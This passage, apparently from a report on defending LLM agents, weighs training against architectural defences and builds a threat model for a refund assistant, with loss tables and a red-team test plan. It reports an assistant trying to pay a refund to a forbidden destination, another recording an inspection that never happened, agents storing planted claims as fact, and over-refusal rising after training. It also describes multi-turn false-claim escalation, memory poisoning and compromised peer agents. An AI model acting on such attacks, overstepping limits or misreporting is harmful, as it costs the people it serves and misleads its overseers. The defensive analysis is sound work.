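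On Qwen-3.6-27B, every rival method raised the failure rate from the original model's 47% to between 55% and 59%. A developer who checks only single prompts could therefore release a model that is easier to steer than the one it replaces.

Even with TRACE, the strongest attack, X-Teaming, succeeded 54% of the time on average and 77% on one model. GPT-4o-mini judged most of the results, and *MultiBreak* found that this judge can miss most of the harmful answers from some models. The untrained Qwen-3.5-27B and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also have identical published scores on all seven attacks, which looks like a copying error. This casts doubt on how much one of them improved, but not on the comparison between training methods.

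The training also raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on safe but alarming-sounding prompts from 5.5% to 17.2%. A gentler setting brought this down to 12.2% but raised the attack success rate from 27% to 31%. Fu and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals with another training method.

Refusing early may not make a conversation much safer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models on ambiguous requests that the user then clarified. Conversations that began with a flat refusal were about as harmful in the end as those that began with a more open answer. When users explained a harmless purpose, models gave more help with little loss of safety. Users who only pushed back got less help, and their conversations were no safer. Training models to ask what the user needs would be better, although an attacker can also invent an explanation.

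### Architecture or better-trained models

Those who favour architectural defences argue that training can't fix a weakness built into the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented while instructions and data share one representation with no enforced separation. Narisetty and colleagues add practical evidence from attacks on twelve published defences, most of them filters or trained models with reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

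Supporters of training can answer that a proof about perfection doesn't establish how often a model fails. Failures can become much rarer, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on planted instructions showed. Supporters can also point out that the external defences have faced far less adaptive testing than the twelve that broke, which Narisetty and colleagues concede.

Advocates of architectural defences reply that attackers can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where planted instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so some attacks were much harder than others. But 63% is still far too high for a system that can make payments. A spending limit caps the loss from a successful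 attack, no matter how many attempts it took.

This argument is convincing for actions. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on external checks, but they report the lost work and the untested attacks. The argument is much weaker for words. A permission check can't stop a misleading summary or a dangerous explanation, because the harm is in the reply itself. A general-purpose chatbot also has to rely mostly on training, since its operator can't list the permitted requests in advance.

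The letting agency needs both, for different assets. It should protect the key and the repair budget with code, and it can accept some lost convenience there because bookings follow a few fixed patterns. The boiler's safety cut-off and the safety of a tenant who smells gas depend on how the model answers, since an assistant that can't release a key to anyone could still explain to a tenant how to defeat the cut-off. The agency should therefore choose a model that does well in long conversations and test it with the agency's own system prompt.

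## A worked threat model for a refund assistant

An invented retailer wants an AI assistant to handle claims about lost parcels. The assistant reads orders, remembers customers between sessions and asks the courier's AI agent whether a parcel went missing. It can refund up to $200 per claim without a person's approval. All figures about the retailer's customers, refunds and losses are assumptions. Most of the possible harm is financial, so the retailer can rank the threats by dollar losses.

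### What the assistant reads and what it protects

The retailer wants to protect its money, its customers' addresses and order histories, and honest customers' access to refunds. The retailer leaves a full privacy analysis to a separate exercise, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do for their health assistant. Text enters the refund assistant's context through five channels.

| Channel | Who controls the text | What it may decide | How long it lasts |
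|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's instructions | The retailer | The refund rules | Until the retailer changes them |
| Customer's messages | The customer, or anyone using their account | Which order the claim concerns | One session |
| Stored notes | The assistant, drawing on what customers say | Preferences, never whether a parcel is lost | Until someone deletes them |
| Order records | The retailer | The price, the address and where a refund goes | As long as the retailer keeps the order |
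| Courier agent's replies | The courier, or whoever controls its agent | Whether the courier lost the parcel | As long as the claim stays on file |

Nothing said in the conversation should change where a refund goes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. It tried to send the money to PayPal anyway, but a check outside the model blocked it. The retailer's refund tool therefore always refunds the card used for the order and doesn't let the assistant enter another destination.

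### Three attackers

**The single-chat customer** builds a false claim over many turns. The customer asks how the retailer handles lost parcels, learns what a refund claim must include, and then talks as though their own parcel had been lost.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu et al., 2026) observed this pattern when it tested six models as shop assistants. Simulated customers, who hadn't seen the shop's policy, tried to get things it forbade and adapted to each reply. In one run, the assistant explained that a technician had to inspect a damaged sofa before the shop would replace it. The customer replied as if the inspection had already happened, and the assistant sent a new sofa. It recorded a technician's finding as the reason, although no technician had visited, so anyone who later checked the record would have found nothing wrong.

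**The returning customer** spreads a claim over several sessions. On Monday the customer mentions that a parcel is late, and on Thursday says that the driver admitted losing it. A week later the customer asks for the refund, and the assistant finds the driver's admission in its own notes.

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) calls this kind of step "evidence poisoning", in which an agent saves false information and later treats it as fact. In *ZoneClaw* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored planted claims in every trial in six of eight test settings. Those claims came from outside content rather than from a customer in conversation, so the rate may not apply to the retailer's assistant, but the weakness is similar.

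**The courier attacker** controls the courier's agent and makes it confirm losses that never happened, while accomplices submit the refund claims. The agent's messages would carry the courier's valid signature, which might even help the attacker. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) reports a case in which a model cited a valid signature as a reason to believe a false claim about somebody else.

### The completed threat table

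The attack classes for the two customers come from Li and colleagues. The returning customer closely but not exactly matches session splitting, because the assistant's own memory combines the pieces. The courier attacker falls outside their classes, which cover people who talk to the model as users.

| Attacker | Channel | Attack class | Observation scope | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
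| Single-chat customer | Messages | Dialogue escalation, often with strategy refinement | One session | The refund tool pays each customer at most $50 a month without the courier's confirmation | $50 per customer, and more for anyone with several accounts |
| Returning customer | Messages, then stored notes | Close to session splitting | Linked sessions | The same $50 limit; notes never count as proof | The assistant may still believe its notes, and a monitor may miss the link |
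| Courier attacker | Courier agent's replies | Compromised peer agent | All claims that the courier confirms | The refund tool pays at most $5,000 a day on the courier's word | $5,000 a day until discovery, or a slow theft that nobody notices |

The retailer puts the limits in the refund tool because other checks don't catch everything. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two defences. Without either, the assistant took a forbidden action or made an unauthorised change in 17.3% of runs. Fixed rules in code reduced this to 8.4%, and a second model that read the conversation reduced it to 6.6%. But the second model blocked at least one action in 24.7% of honest conversations, compared with 2.6% for the fixed rules. In those conversations, the fixed rules blocked only actions the task didn't authorise. Fixed rules therefore suit the retailer better, and the dollar limits cap the loss when a false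 story gets past them.

A monitor may miss the returning customer even if it reads every session. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested one monitor that judged each session separately and another that read all the sessions together. Both caught only about half as many attacks when the evidence was visible only across sessions. A monitor that kept just the 50 most telling fragments did not show this drop. The test was small and used only Claude models, but it supports keeping a short list of the customer's claims about each order and who has confirmed them.

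### Expected and worst-case losses

Suppose 100 customers a month try to get a false refund. Each makes three independent tries, each within its own chat and with an 11% chance of success. By the retry formula, 1 − 0.89³ = 29.5% of them succeed. At $200 each, they cost the retailer about $5,900 a month. The $50 limit on unverified refunds cuts this to about $1,475.

Another 20 customers a month spread a claim over several sessions, and a quarter of them succeed. The false note stays in memory, so each successful customer collects two refunds of $200. The expected loss is 20 × 0.25 × $400 = $2,000 a month. The $50 limit applies to the total a customer receives in a month without confirmation, so it cuts the expected loss to 20 × 0.25 × $50 = $250.

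The courier's agent handles 2,000 claims a month. If an attacker controlled it for a month and made it confirm every claim at the full $200, the retailer would lose up to $400,000. The $50 limit wouldn't apply, because these refunds have the courier's confirmation. The daily cap limits the loss to $10,000 if the retailer discovers the compromise within two days. To compare this with the monthly losses, the retailer guesses that such a compromise happens once in five years, or in one month out of 60.

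In the next table, the worst case for hostile customers is a month in which all of them succeed, and the worst case for the courier attacker is a single compromise.

| Attacker | Expected monthly loss, no limits | With limits | Worst case, no limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-chat customer | $5,900 | $1,475 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Returning customer | $2,000 | $250 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
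| Courier attacker | $6,667 | $167 | $400,000 | $10,000 |

Without limits, the courier attacker poses both the highest expected loss and the highest worst-case loss. Once limits are in place, the single-chat customer poses the highest expected loss, although the courier attacker still poses the highest worst-case loss. The retailer should therefore introduce the daily cap first and then address the threat from the single-chat customer.

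The once-in-five-years guess is the weakest figure in the table. If the true rate were once in fifty years, the courier attacker's expected loss without limits would fall to $667 a month, the lowest of the three. The worst case would still be $400,000, which is a good reason to introduce the cap even if the guessed rate is far too high.

The $10,000 figure also depends on quick discovery. An attacker who took $500 a day might go unnoticed for a year and collect more than $180,000. To catch this, staff should phone the courier's depot every day to check a few confirmed losses, rather than checking through the agent.

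Both limits can also delay refunds for honest customers. If the courier's agent can't confirm the loss, someone who really did lose a $180 coat gets $50 at once and waits for a person to approve the rest. The courier normally confirms about $1,300 in refunds a day, so the daily cap leaves room for more losses than usual, but honest customers might have to wait after a flood at a depot.

### Why a published rate cannot replace the 11%

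Conley and Chang's multi-turn success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 11.16%, but it measures how often the model alone produced forbidden text, without an operator's instructions or a refund tool, so it isn't good evidence for the retailer's 11%. A refund request isn't forbidden in itself, and whether a particular one is false depends on what happened to the parcel.

The tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues are much closer to the retailer's case, but they can't supply the number either. In the same runs, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 28.2% or 6.0% of the time, depending on what counts as failure. The lower figure counts only runs in which it did something forbidden. The higher figure also includes runs in which it resisted the customer's demand but then failed to complete a permitted request, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. A shop should care about both kinds of failure, but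 only forbidden refunds belong in a calculation of stolen money.

With three independent tries and no limits, the retailer would lose about $3,400 a month if each try had a 6.0% chance of success, and about $12,600 if each had a 28.2% chance. The kind of request matters even more. By the broader measure, the six models' average failure rate was 0% for returning a final-sale item and 92.6% for changing the contact details used to recover an account.

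### Measuring the retailer's own rate

The retailer can test a copy of the live assistant that has the same model, instructions, memory and tools, but uses invented orders and no real money. Testers write 100 false stories about lost parcels and try each three times. A story succeeds if the refund tool pays anything that the policy forbids, whatever the assistant says in the chat. Testers should run the stories with and without the $50 limit, because the limit may hide how often the assistant accepts a false story.

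This directly measures the chance of success within three tries, so the retailer doesn't need the retry formula. If 30 of the 100 stories succeeded, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. The monthly loss without limits would then probably be between $4,200 and $7,800.

It is more important to write many different stories than to run many versions of a few. Hashemi Rad and colleagues made nine versions of each of 17 stories. If all 153 results were independent, the margin of error for one model would be 7 to 8 points, but allowing for the similarity between versions widens it to about 18.

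The testers should know the refund policy, because real customers can read it on the retailer's website. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) compared automated attackers on airline tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. An attacker that knew the policy and planned around it succeeded in 70.0% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer that pursued the same requests without a strategy.

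Some of the test chats should begin with an unrelated, honest request. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues did this, the average failure rate for claims about missing items rose from 22.2% to 75.4%. This is the broader measure, so part of the rise may be lost service rather than lost money. When they sent two of the models the whole policy again before the false claim, the failure rate across all the stories was 51.3%, compared with 50.4% without the reminder, so the retailer shouldn't expect a reminder to solve the problem.

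Each false story also needs a true counterpart, to check that honest customers still get their refunds. An agent can notice the right evidence and still fail to give a refund. In a case from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), an agent holding a buyer's payment had a record that the courier had delivered to the wrong address. The buyer was due a refund, but the agent kept the money on hold.

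### If the tries are not independent

Three tries usually help an attacker less than the retry formula suggests, because some stories are much more convincing than others. Nakash and colleagues repeated each attack on shop assistants four times. The table compares their three-try results with those expected if the tries were independent.

| Model acting as the assistant | One try | Three tries, if independent | Three tries, measured |
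|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 40% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.3% | 46% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.7% | 68% | 43.3% |

The useful result is the gap between the last two columns. The rates themselves don't apply to lost parcels, because these are older models and the attacks tried to make the assistant skip an identity check.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula that allows for such differences. It assumes that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two settings, α and β. The average chance per try is α/(α + β), and a smaller sum α + β means that the stories differ more. The chance of at least one success in three tries is

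1 − β(β + 1)(β + 2) / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)(α + β + 2)].

With α = 0.11 and β = 0.89, the average is still 11%, but only 19.0% of customers succeed within three tries. These settings give slightly less variation than the results of Nakash and colleagues imply.

Customers can also learn from a refusal, which makes their next try more likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success rises from 11% on the first try to 20% on the second and 30% on the third. Then 1 − 0.89 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 50.2% of customers succeed within three tries.

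| How the three tries are related | Customers who succeed | Monthly loss, no limits | With the $50 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each repeats the first result | 11.0% | $2,200 | $550 |
| Some stories are much stronger than others | 19.0% | $3,800 | $950 |
| Independent | 29.5% | $5,900 | $1,475 |
| Customers learn from refusals | 50.2% | $10,000 | $2,500 |

Without limits, learning raises the expected loss from the single-chat customer above that from the courier attacker. If every try repeats the first result, the expected loss from the single-chat customer falls to $2,200, close to the returning customer's $2,000. With limits, the single-chat customer stays first in every row.

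Customers can also learn from each other. If one of them published a story that always worked, all 100 could succeed in the same month. The retailer would lose $20,000 without limits or $5,000 with them, and more than 100 people would probably try the story.

### Tests that could show the model is wrong

The retailer should write down in advance which results would contradict its threat model.

In a courier drill, run on the test copy, a stand-in for the courier's agent confirms every claim that a parcel was lost. Refunds have to stop at $5,000 a day, even when many claims arrive at once, and staff who haven't been told about the drill have to notice within two days. The worst-case loss is $10,000 if they notice in two days and $30,000 if they take six.

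To test the assistant's memory, a tester plants a false claim in one session and asks for a refund in another. If the assistant pays more than $50 without the courier's confirmation, the limit doesn't work. If it cites its own note as proof, it is giving its notes more authority than the map allows. Testers should also test the memory with honest customers, because *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a risk that an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and starts giving them to customers who signed for their goods.

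**A monthly audit.** Suppose the assistant makes 300 unverified refunds a month. The model predicts that about 30 of them go to single-chat customers with false claims, so a random sample of 50 should contain about five. If the prediction is right, fewer than one audit in a hundred would find 12 or more. A low count is weaker evidence against the prediction, because staff can't detect every lie about a parcel missing from a doorstep.

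The retailer expects the limits to delay at most one honest claim in 20. If they delay more, it has underestimated how much its controls burden honest customers.

### When to revise the model

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that an agent's reliability can change after an update while its published description stays the same. The retailer's contract should therefore require the courier to announce updates to its agent. The retailer can also test the agent every week by asking about 20 parcels whose delivery outcomes the retailer already knows.

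| Event | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The retailer changes the model, its instructions or the refund limits | The test with 100 stories |
| The assistant gains a tool, or its notes last longer | The map of channels and the memory test |
| The courier updates its agent, or the retailer adds another courier | The courier drill and the questions about known parcels |
| The agent gives a wrong answer about a known parcel | The decision to accept its confirmations at all |
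| Refunds reach the daily cap, or the courier's confirmations double in a week | The estimate of how often the courier's agent is compromised, once staff have found the cause |
| Several customers tell the same unusual story | The number of hostile customers and their chance of success |
| An audit finds 12 or more false claims | Every estimate for the single-chat customer |
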